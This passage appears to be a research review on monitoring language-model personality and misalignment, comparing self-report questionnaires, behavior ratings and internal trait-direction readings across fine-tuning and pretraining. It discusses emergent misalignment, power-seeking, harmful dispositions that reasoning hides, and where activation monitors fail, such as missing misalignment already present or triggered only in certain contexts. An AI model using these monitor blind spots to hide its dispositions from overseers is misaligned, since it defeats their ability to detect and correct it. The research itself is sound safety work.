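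Three of the five correlations show modest agreement, and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. Even for extraversion, the questionnaire accounts for only 16% of the variation in the judge's scores. A small sample or narrow range doesn't explain the weak agreement well, because the test used 100 adapters trained toward opposite ends of each trait. The judge was also fairly consistent. Its repeated scores for the same answers correlated at 0.73 to 0.90 on ten related adapters, according to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, another of the project's pages.

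A habit of agreeing is a more likely cause. Before any training, the parent model's answers averaged 4.64 out of 5 on forward-keyed items and 2.88 on reverse-keyed ones. The bias formula from Meyer's group gives (4.64 + 2.88)/2 − 3 = 0.76, so the model leaned about three-quarters of a point toward agreement. Across the adapters, this tendency alone correlated at 0.72 with the neuroticism score. Adapters for disagreeable adjectives averaged 0.942 for agreeableness on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly higher than the 0.918 average for adapters for agreeable adjectives.

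These results are nearly the reverse of those in *The Personality Illusion*, where persona prompts changed self-reports much more than behavior. Wording may explain the difference. A prompt that tells a model to be agreeable uses the same vocabulary as the questionnaire. The adapters learned from example answers written by another language model, which had to avoid naming the trait, so they could pick up the manner without learning to associate it with the trait's name. Further training on 12,000 transcripts in which the model reflected on itself and conversed in character moved self-reports toward the intended trait by only 0.019.

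The project also used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that adapts human questionnaires to real-world scenarios, according to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 1,600 TRAIT questions, the adapters for opposite ends of a trait differed in the expected direction on all five traits. The project reports no correlation between TRAIT and the judge's scores, so it isn't clear that the test predicts open-ended behavior. But the adapters changed how the model answered questions about concrete situations, and the Big Five Inventory missed much of that change.

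## Testing internal trait readings after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can give harmful answers and still call itself aligned. Internal readings avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model's description of itself. But all training changes a model's activations, so a trait reading may shift even after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Two studies have compared internal readings with behavior, one as training went on and the other as the training data got worse. The readings agreed well with behavior in models that answer directly, but in a model that can reason before answering, the agreement depended on whether reasoning was on.

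### Predicting misalignment from seven shifts

For trait-space monitoring, Nghiem and colleagues computed trait directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they used five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, each paired with 30 questions. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the model never had to write a harmful response.

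They kept these directions fixed and, at regular checkpoints during training, measured the model's shift from its parent along all seven, using the 115 neutral prompts described earlier. Each checkpoint therefore has seven numbers:

Δp = (Δs₁, Δs₂, …, Δs₇)

A regressor, a formula or program fitted to predict one number from others, then converted the seven shifts into a predicted misalignment rate. The main type was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. The researchers fitted a separate regressor for each model, using checkpoints where they had already measured behavior.

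The measure of behavior came from 72 open-ended questions, which each checkpoint answered once. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the misalignment rate is the share that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, leaving out refusals, code and incoherent text. A checkpoint was labeled dangerous if its rate was above 6%, which is about five answers out of 72, so a single answer can change the label near the threshold.

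The regressors were fitted on fine-tunes trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless dataset that included some harmful requests with compliant answers. They were then tested on fine-tunes trained on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Four models were each trained three times on each new dataset, giving 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

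The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, was 0.989.

The professional advice dataset included law and security, two subjects on which models in the previous section gave harmful answers but called themselves aligned. The monitor missed only three dangerous checkpoints on this dataset. Nobody asked these fine-tuned models to describe themselves, so we don't know whether their self-reports would have been wrong.

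The test covered 468 checkpoints, but many were easy to classify. All 24 runs on the two advice datasets became dangerous and all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe, so a program that could only recognize training on advice would get many of the labels right. The monitor was also trained on measured behavior, whereas the questionnaire studies did not fit their scores to behavior before using them.

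A second behavioral test used different questions and a different judge. Within each of the four models, the predicted misalignment rate correlated with the loss of safety on this test at 0.91 to 0.95. These correlations are across checkpoints, so they are high partly because both measures tend to rise as harmful training continues.

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, it first raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where behavior crossed the threshold. It did so earlier in four runs and later in the other four. Its main benefit is that it can replace frequent behavioral testing, which takes more computing and requires a judge to rate every answer.

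### The evil direction on its own

Most persona-vector studies follow one trait at a time. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, found a strong correlation between a fine-tune's shift along a trait direction and the trait it expressed, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). To test a single direction on their own fine-tunes, Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt Chen's direction for "evil" from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses per model. They measured each checkpoint's shift along it on 20 prompts and fitted the same kinds of regressor:

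| Input | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Evil direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |

The researchers compare the top row with the bottom one because a linear regressor performed better on the calibration data for the evil direction. The evil direction flags nearly as many dangerous checkpoints but also wrongly flags a quarter of the safe ones.

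The two linear rows use a regressor that predicts the misalignment rate from a weighted sum of its inputs. In those rows, the evil direction alone did about as well as all seven directions. Using all seven helped only when the regressor could respond to thresholds and combinations of inputs, as a random forest can.

The low rate of false alarms also depends on the choice of regressor. Gradient boosting, another flexible method, ranked checkpoints slightly better than the random forest on the calibration data. But on the new datasets it raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe checkpoints, compared with 2.0% for the forest.

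What the directions represent matters more than how many there are. Seven directions for qualities such as formality, humor and warmth missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A random forest that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8%, which is close to the full monitor's miss rate. However, a low miss rate doesn't rule out frequent false alarms.

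### Two Llama runs with the same shift

Nghiem and colleagues combined the seven shifts into one overall measure of change, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that varied most across their calibration runs. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation. Models that move along it mostly lose harmlessness and helpfulness and gain power-seeking.

Two Llama fine-tunes moved almost the same distance along this axis, about 0.49 on the researchers' scale. The one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, which counts as safe, while the one trained on wrong professional advice had a rate of 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, but the weighted sum did not reflect this.

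For example, suppose the score on the axis is 0.8 times the loss of harmlessness plus 0.6 times the gain in power-seeking. A model that loses 0.5 in harmlessness and gains nothing in power-seeking scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A model that loses 0.2 in harmlessness and gains 0.4 in power-seeking also scores 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. If only the gain in power-seeking made models misbehave, the second model would misbehave and the first wouldn't, even though their scores are the same.

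A random forest that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of all the dangerous test checkpoints. The two Llama runs match on that axis, which shows why a large overall shift is weak evidence of a harmful one. The match is not on the evil direction, so it isn't evidence that the evil direction would have failed to distinguish the two runs.

### Shifts caused by harmless training

The researchers fine-tuned each model on two versions of the same dataset to test whether the monitor detects harmful content or just fine-tuning. Both versions used the same prompts, which asked for stories about extreme sports. The narrators endorsed reckless behavior in one version, and GPT-4o wrote cautious stories for the other.

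The reckless stories produced misalignment rates of 7.4–26.4%, depending on the model, and the cautious ones produced at most 0.5%, but both moved the readings. In Llama, the cautious stories shifted the seven readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high for them. Across all models, the monitor missed six of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised two false alarms among the 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

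This is better evidence than the main test because the prompts and the amount of training were the same in both versions. The monitor must have responded to something in the stories themselves, though that could include differences in style between the original dataset and GPT-4o's writing.

Longer training makes harmless shifts harder to interpret. The researchers trained all four models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, for 626 steps, about five times as long as the main runs. Misalignment stayed below the threshold in every model, but an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

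Adding the number of training steps and the shift per step to the alarm's inputs removed nearly all these false alarms. With them, the alarm also flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. The seven directions didn't help here. A similar alarm that used the step number and the shifts along all seven directions flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

A large common shift may be typical of fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that in 24 fine-tunes of a base model, roughly half of each shift's length lay along a direction they all shared. A researcher who compares a fine-tune only with its parent therefore can't tell how much of the shift any other training would also have caused.

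### Changing the training method or the starting point

All of these runs used LoRA, which trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning changes every weight. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA-based monitors to fully fine-tuned models, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

The monitor's ranking was more reliable than its alarm threshold. With LoRA, the shift along the main axis grew over roughly 60 training steps, but with full fine-tuning it leveled off within ten, so the monitor predicted rates that were too low. Lowering the threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers found the right threshold using the test results, which a developer wouldn't have.

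Full fine-tuning can also move the reading in the opposite direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They computed a direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses, then compared it with the shift that training caused. LoRA with the smallest adapter moved the model slightly toward the misaligned side (a cosine of 0.17), and full fine-tuning slightly away from it (−0.10).

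Behavior followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning with small LoRA adapters, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. So the reading correctly showed that identical data had affected the two models differently. Checking the training data alone would not have revealed this difference.

Interventions during training give some evidence that such directions help produce the behavior. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so it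 may have blocked more than misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt found the reverse in one case. They steered a model away from the misaligned direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24 to 50%. They think overtly harmful data can spread the behavior across more of the model than one direction covers. If so, a small shift along that direction doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior.

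Trait-space monitors also need suitable examples of danger to learn from. When Nghiem and colleagues tested monitors on bad medical advice that they had left out of the calibration data, the monitors missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. But the examples don't have to be about the same subject as the test data. Monitors calibrated with the reckless sports stories and no harmful advice missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from advice datasets.

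When training began from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm. It measures only changes from that starting model, so it can't detect misalignment that was already there.

### Training with known shares of harmful advice

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, controlled exactly how much harmful material each fine-tune received. He tested Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026 on two small models, so its results need to be replicated.

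Each fine-tune used the same 6,000 medical questions, but Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The remaining answers were correct. He measured each fine-tune against the 0% version instead of the parent model, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of training on medical questions.

His main test of behavior had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined resources, access or influence beyond what the task required. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the answers. With Qwen's reasoning on, the share of aligned answers fell from 96.6% for the 0% fine-tune to 84.5% for the 100% fine-tune.

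Kaplan compared two fine-tunes' answers to the same wording of the same question, which removes variation caused by differences in question difficulty. To calculate the uncertainty, he treated the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent observations.

As a null test, he also had every version of each model answer all the questions twice. The model was the same both times, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. Across 40 pairs, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. It was statistically significant in two pairs, which is what chance would produce.

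Kaplan took the internal trait readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code and the same 115 prompts. He reports each reading as a percentage of the shift between the 0% and 100% fine-tunes. Power-seeking is the trait closest to self-interest.

In Llama, the readings and the behavior moved in the same direction. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had covered 94% of its full shift, while aligned answers had dropped by 18.6 points, or 61% of the 30.6-point drop at 100%. Kaplan nevertheless describes both measures as near their full shift at 75%. The model gave harmful answers to 26% of new medical questions at 75% and 53% at 100%, which is another sign that the reading leveled off sooner than the behavior. Because so few proportions of harmful data were tested, the Llama results support agreement on direction more than on size.

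### What happens when Qwen reasons

Qwen's results depend on whether its reasoning was on. The table gives the drop in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points, and the share of new medical questions that the model answered harmfully:

| Harmful training data | Power-seeking reading | Drop, reasoning off | Drop, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, off | Harmful medical answers, on |
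|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 54% | 7% |

When 75% of the training data is harmful, the share of aligned answers falls by 30.4 points with reasoning off and by 1.2 points with it on, which is well within the noise. The weights are the same in both cases, so anyone who tested the model only with reasoning on would wrongly conclude that the harmful training had no effect.

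The self-interest questions are an imperfect test of behavior. A chatbot can't take most of the actions they describe, so it often answers by saying what it would do, which is close to a self-report. The medical answers test behavior more directly, because giving advice is something the model actually does, and they show the same gap.

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, the condition in which Qwen's behavior shifts. Across the six rows, the power-seeking reading has a correlation of 0.99 with the drop in that condition. With reasoning on, behavior had barely changed by the time the reading had covered 71% of its range. The correlation is still 0.84, mostly because of the last two rows, so reporting it alone would hide the most important result in the table.

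A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At 75% harmful data, aligned answers fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning but by 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, and in most cases the model hadn't finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence gave a drop of about 15 points, compared with 22.9 with no reasoning in that run. Having some text before the answer may therefore account for part of the effect, but this result is less certain.

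With 75% harmful data, the end of the model's reasoning was aligned 94.8% of the time and its answers 95.1%, so the model didn't seem to be reaching harmful conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them in its answers. This check was rough because the model that classified the reasoning had been validated only on answers.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly.
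- Reasoning may give Qwen's original safety training a chance to override the newer habit.
- Reasoning pushes every version of the model close to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for a difference to show.

The lack of room can't explain everything, because a 30-point drop would still be visible in a model that starts at 97%. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the harmful behavior should then appear with reasoning on too.

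Reasoning sometimes makes behavior worse. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that four Qwen3 models did worse on three safety tests when reasoning was turned on. On one test, the misalignment rate of Qwen3-32B was 30.2% with reasoning and 4.5% without. An internal reading taken without reasoning could therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is when it reasons.

### A wrong prediction or a hidden disposition

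The power-seeking projection was a misleading predictor of Qwen's behavior with reasoning on, the model's usual setting. At 75% harmful data, the projection indicated that most of the change had already happened, but users would have seen almost none.

Kaplan favors the view that the projection detected a real change in Qwen's disposition, meaning what the model tends to do when nothing interferes. On this view, reasoning hides the change. The main support is that switching off reasoning brings out the harmful behavior without further training. This is a practical risk because operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

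The correlation of 0.99 overstates the evidence for that view. The share of harmful data drives both the reading and the behavior, so any internal measure that rises steadily with harmful data would correlate strongly with behavior. The six rows also all describe versions of one model trained on one set of questions. Two fine-tunes that differed only in their random starting point had power-seeking readings that differed by 16% of the full shift, which is most of the gap between the 50% and 75% rows.

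The reading is also not specific to harm. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful content, although the model became no more self-interested. Comparing these fine-tunes only with the parent model would therefore show a large shift toward power-seeking even in the model trained only on correct advice.

Part of that shift might reflect a real change in some other behavior. With reasoning off, the model fine-tuned on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original Qwen's. The trait directions overlap, so a loss of harmlessness could also move the power-seeking reading. Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison, and it rests on only 35 requests.

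A projection can also miss a disposition that appears only in certain situations. *Knowingly Wrong* describes models, trained by Dubiński and colleagues, that look aligned on general questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. The 115 neutral prompts are also general questions, so readings taken on them might look normal for such a model. Neither monitoring study tested this.

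A researcher could help settle what happened in Qwen by letting the model reason and then projecting the activations just before its answer begins. If the power-seeking reading fell back toward that of the 0% fine-tune, projections would track behavior both with and without reasoning, provided the researcher takes them in the same setting as the behavior. If the reading stayed high while the answers were aligned, the projection would be measuring something that reasoning overrides, and users couldn't use it to predict how the model will behave when it reasons.

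## Repeating the comparison in base models and across training stages

Projections, questionnaires and behavior ratings can all describe a chat model's default character. A base model has no default character, so each measure describes whichever character the text suggests. Comparing the measures makes sense only if the text suggests the same character for all three.

### Whose answers a base model gives

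A base model's answer to a questionnaire item depends on who seems to be filling in the form. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) specified this person by telling each model to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of an animal-shelter worker. The resulting self-report describes the person in the biography.

Combining 50 biographies with different wordings of the instructions gave 1,250 versions of the prompt. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires under every version. Across the versions, the correlation between matching scales on the two questionnaires averaged −0.01 to 0.05 in the six base models and 0.28 to 0.90 in the twelve models trained to follow instructions.

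These correlations show whether a prompt that produces a high extraversion score on one questionnaire also produces a high one on the other. They don't compare one model with another. The biographies reveal little about personality, so the base models may have had little to respond to. The instruction-trained models did respond consistently to something in the same prompts, though it could have been the wording of the instructions.

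*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* tests a different kind of self-report, in which a model predicts how fine-tuning it on one trait would change its other traits. Qwen3.5-9B-Base's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.25 with the actual changes, about the same as its chat version's (0.23). Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35 when it predicted the changes in Qwen and another model, so Qwen's answers probably reflect general knowledge about which traits go together.

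The base model's behavior predicted the effects of fine-tuning much better. When the researchers showed the model eight examples of a trait and scored how it then behaved, the changes in its other traits correlated at 0.67 with the changes caused by fine-tuning.

### Reading answers from probabilities

A base model may not write a usable answer to a questionnaire, so researchers often infer its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. An early example, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022), turned 50 Big Five items into sentences for the older models BERT and GPT-2 to complete, and counted the most probable answer as each model's choice.

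A common method today is to list the options under letters and record the probability that each letter comes next. Dividing each probability by their total gives a distribution over the options:

P(option k) = p_k / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D + p_E)

Suppose the options run from A for "strongly agree" (5 points) to E for "strongly disagree" (1 point), and the model gives the letters probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. Dividing each by their total, 0.10, gives a distribution of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, with an average answer of 4.25. Researchers should also report the total, because the division hides that the model gave a 90% probability to something other than an answer.

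The 4.25 may also reflect a preference for the letter A. If A instead means "strongly disagree", with the rest of the scale also reversed, and the letters keep the same probabilities, the average answer becomes 1.75. The average over both orders is 3, the midpoint. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* makes this correction by presenting every scale in both directions.

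Correcting for the order of the options may leave very little signal in a base model's questionnaire answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. All the models favored particular letters or positions. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the options, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models varied more between questions, but most of their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census results.

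If personality items give the same result, a base model will score near the midpoint on every trait, and the questionnaire can't predict differences in behavior. The survey covered subjects such as income and health insurance, so this still needs to be tested, but it is a reason to be cautious about the base-model questionnaire scores in *The Personality Illusion*.

A model may have the relevant information even if its questionnaire profile is flat. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models can tell plausible events from implausible ones. Most ways of asking gave results no better than chance, but the probabilities the same models assigned to the sentences showed substantial knowledge, in both base and instruction-trained models. This is a reason to score whole responses by their probability, as Song and colleagues did in their comparison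 with questionnaires. The method doesn't require a model to follow instructions or choose a letter, so it could be used on base models.

### Directions and ratings from continued text

For each trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted base models with 20 situations, combined with ten descriptions of a character called Alex. Alex had the trait in five of the descriptions and its opposite in the other five. The model continued the text for up to 64 tokens, and a judge filtered the continuations for the trait and for coherence.

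The behavior test used 20 new situations without a description of Alex's character. One begins "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". In an example from early in training, the ordinary continuation is that he makes products nobody else can make. After steering toward "evil", the continuation is that the only way to get rid of competitors is to kill them. The judge rates what a character does in a story, which isn't the same as a chat model giving a user harmful advice.

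The direction also depends on the kind of text used to build it. For "evil", the researchers also built directions from dialogues in which Alex speaks and from short stories. The three directions had pairwise cosines below 0.5, although each could raise "evil" scores in the other kinds of text. Projections onto the dialogue and story directions could therefore rank the same responses quite differently.

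A fair comparison in a base model would use the same character for both measures. The same description of Alex could come before a questionnaire he fills in and before a situation in which he acts. The projection would be taken just before he acts. Varying the description would show whether Alex's answers or the projections track his actions more closely. Moskvoretskii's group did not make this comparison because they gave no questionnaires, and neither did the questionnaire studies above, which built no trait directions.

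### When trait directions appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built directions at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of text. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To test a direction v, they steered the model with

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation in that model and c sets the strength as a fraction of that length. Fixing c makes the push comparable across checkpoints whose activations differ in size. The outcome is the rise in the judge's score from 0 to 100, compared with the same model without steering.

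At 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the way through training, directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness already raised the scores for those traits by 10, 12 and 17 points. Random directions of the same strength and directions built after shuffling the positive and negative labels had almost no effect. At the two earlier checkpoints, the model couldn't write enough coherent text showing the traits, so the directions may have formed before the method could detect them.

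The researchers obtained a direction for humor later, at 21 billion tokens, and even at the end of pretraining it raised the score by only five points.

The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early in training. Malicious continuations also became more sadistic as training went on, and sycophantic ones relied less on avoiding the issue. A projection onto "evil" may therefore measure somewhat different things at different checkpoints.

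A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Directions for the three traits tested in that model already existed at its earliest available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens of training, so testing it can't confirm how early they form.

### Steering the finished chat model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then used directions from the base model to steer the final OLMo-3 chat model. The table shows the rise in the judge's score:

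| Source of the direction | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | No direction |
| Base model, 210 billion tokens | 5.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Base model, 3.0 trillion tokens | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Base model, end of pretraining | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Chat model itself | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

The researchers conclude that directions formed early in pretraining remain effective in the chat model, but this overstates the effect of the earliest ones. The first "evil" direction has a statistically significant effect (p < 0.001) of only a tenth of a point out of 100. The first two impoliteness directions have effects indistinguishable from zero. Only the earliest sycophancy direction has an appreciable effect.

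Directions from the end of pretraining transfer better, producing 13–58% of the effect of the chat model's own directions. (For impoliteness, the two tests used different layers and steering strengths.) This transfer supports the view that further training builds on characters the base model has already learned. It could also help when a chat model refuses to write the examples needed for a direction, as gpt-oss-20b did for "evil". Researchers with access to the base model could build the direction there instead.

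### What preference optimization dampens

The researchers also tested OLMo-3 after each of the three steps that made it a chat model. These are the effects of the directions from the end of pretraining:

| Trait | After supervised training | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
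| Humorous | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Preference optimization roughly halved the effect of steering for three traits and reduced it by about a fifth for sycophancy. Reinforcement learning made little further difference, except for humor, where the effects were already small. All three versions answered in the ordinary chat format, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the base model, which continued stories about Alex.

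"Dampening" here means that the same amount of steering produces less of the trait. It doesn't measure how often the model was malicious or sycophantic without steering. If ordinary projections follow the same pattern, a given rise in projection would go with a smaller change in behavior after preference optimization, and a warning threshold set on an earlier version of the model would raise too many false alarms.

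When each version was steered with its own direction, preference optimization still reduced the effects for evil, sycophancy and humor, but the effect for impoliteness rose from 2.5 to 17.8 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the low starting value to polite examples in the supervised training. But that training can't have removed the capacity for rudeness, because the base model's direction raised impoliteness by 20 points in the same supervised version. The test with the supervised version's own direction used a different layer and weaker steering, which may explain its smaller effect.

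### Steering and prediction

All these results concern steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test whether responses or checkpoints that project further along a direction show more of the trait. That matters because a direction can steer behavior well and still predict it poorly, as the empathy directions did in chat models.

Suppose ordinary responses vary along a direction for two unrelated reasons. The trait moves the projection by a typical 0.2 units, and the subject of the conversation moves it by 1 unit. If behavior depends only on the trait, its correlation with the projection is

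0.2 / √(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 0.20

Adding 3 units to the activation moves it 15 times as far as the trait normally does and may well change the model's behavior dramatically, but the correlation for unsteered responses would still be 0.20.

The researchers had most of the material for a direct test. They could have projected the activation at the end of each situation, before the continuation began, and correlated the projections with the judge's scores within each checkpoint. This would also have avoided comparing activations that differ in size.

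### The shift that fine-tunes share

Comparing fine-tuned models again raises the problem of the activation shift they share. An appendix to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measures this shift. The researchers trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait. They then ran 50 neutral prompts through every copy and recorded the average shift in layer 31 activations from the base model.

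About 52% of each shift's length lay along one shared axis. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. So even models trained toward traits that were opposites in behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, moved in broadly similar directions.

The shared axis makes negative cosines hard to obtain. If 52% of the length of two shifts lies along it, and the remaining parts have a cosine of c, the cosine between the whole shifts is

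0.52² + (1 − 0.52²) · c ≈ 0.27 + 0.73c

If the remainders are unrelated (c = 0), the total similarity is 0.27. It is negative only if c is below −0.37, so changes with mildly opposed remainders would still look similar. The researchers therefore removed the shared axis and compared the remainders directly. Those for behaviorally opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68).

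This analysis used an earlier version of the dataset with a somewhat different list of traits. The paper's main results come from newer models and data, so the 52% figure may not apply to them.

### Why raw projections can misrank fine-tunes

A fine-tune's projection onto a trait direction includes part of the shared shift unless that shift is at right angles to the trait direction. A fine-tune that has moved much further along the shared axis than others, perhaps because it trained for longer, can therefore appear to have more of the trait.

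There are two ways to subtract the shared shift, and they have different effects. Take the trait direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose that many fine-tunes have an average shift of (0, 3), so that the shared axis is (0, 1). Two of these fine-tunes give:

| Fine-tune | Shift | Raw projection | Minus the average shift | With the shared axis removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 4) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
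| B | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Subtracting the average shift lowers both projections by the same 2.4. This makes zero more useful, since a positive number now means more change than is typical for fine-tuning, but it can't change the ranking or any correlation with behavior. Removing the shared axis subtracts each model's own movement along it, 4 units for A and 2 for B, which puts B ahead.

Removing the axis isn't always right, because the shared change may include real changes in behavior. In its newer experiments, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* found that fine-tuning tended to make the chat model Qwen3.5-9B refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user, whatever trait the training targeted. Across 24 traits, this shared drift in behavior had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. Fine-tuning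 seemed to undo some of the training that had made the model an assistant. A monitor that removed the matching change in activations could miss this loss of safety.

The models in the activation study started as base models, so drift back toward a base model can't explain their shared axis. The axis may instead reflect learning to answer questions in the style of the training examples.

A safer control is a second model trained on the same prompts but with answers that don't show the trait, like Kaplan's fine-tune on correct medical answers. If each fine-tune has its own control, subtracting the control's shift from the fine-tune's shift can correct the ranking while keeping the changes that only the trait examples caused.

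### Behavioral factors without matching directions

In the earlier dataset, factor analysis of behavior had found six groups of related traits. Only one of these factors, Empathy, reappeared in the activation shifts more clearly than chance would predict. Grouping the shifts directly gave five clusters that only partly matched the behavioral factors. The newer dataset has three behavioral factors, which recur in all three models tested, but the researchers haven't compared them with activations.

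This mismatch is weaker evidence against projections than it may seem. The researchers compared the whole change in each model, including style, vocabulary and anything else the examples taught, instead of building trait directions by contrasting responses with and without a trait. Suppose that, with the shared axis removed, one model has shifted by (1, 3, 0) and another by (−1, 0, 3). The cosine between these shifts is −0.1, so they look almost unrelated. Yet they project to 1 and −1 on the trait direction (1, 0, 0), which would show that the models moved in opposite directions on that trait.

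Whether real trait directions would do this for the 24 fine-tunes is unknown. The researchers could find out by building a direction for each trait in Qwen3-8B-Base, projecting every fine-tune's shift onto it, and correlating the projections with behavior scores, with and without the shared axis.
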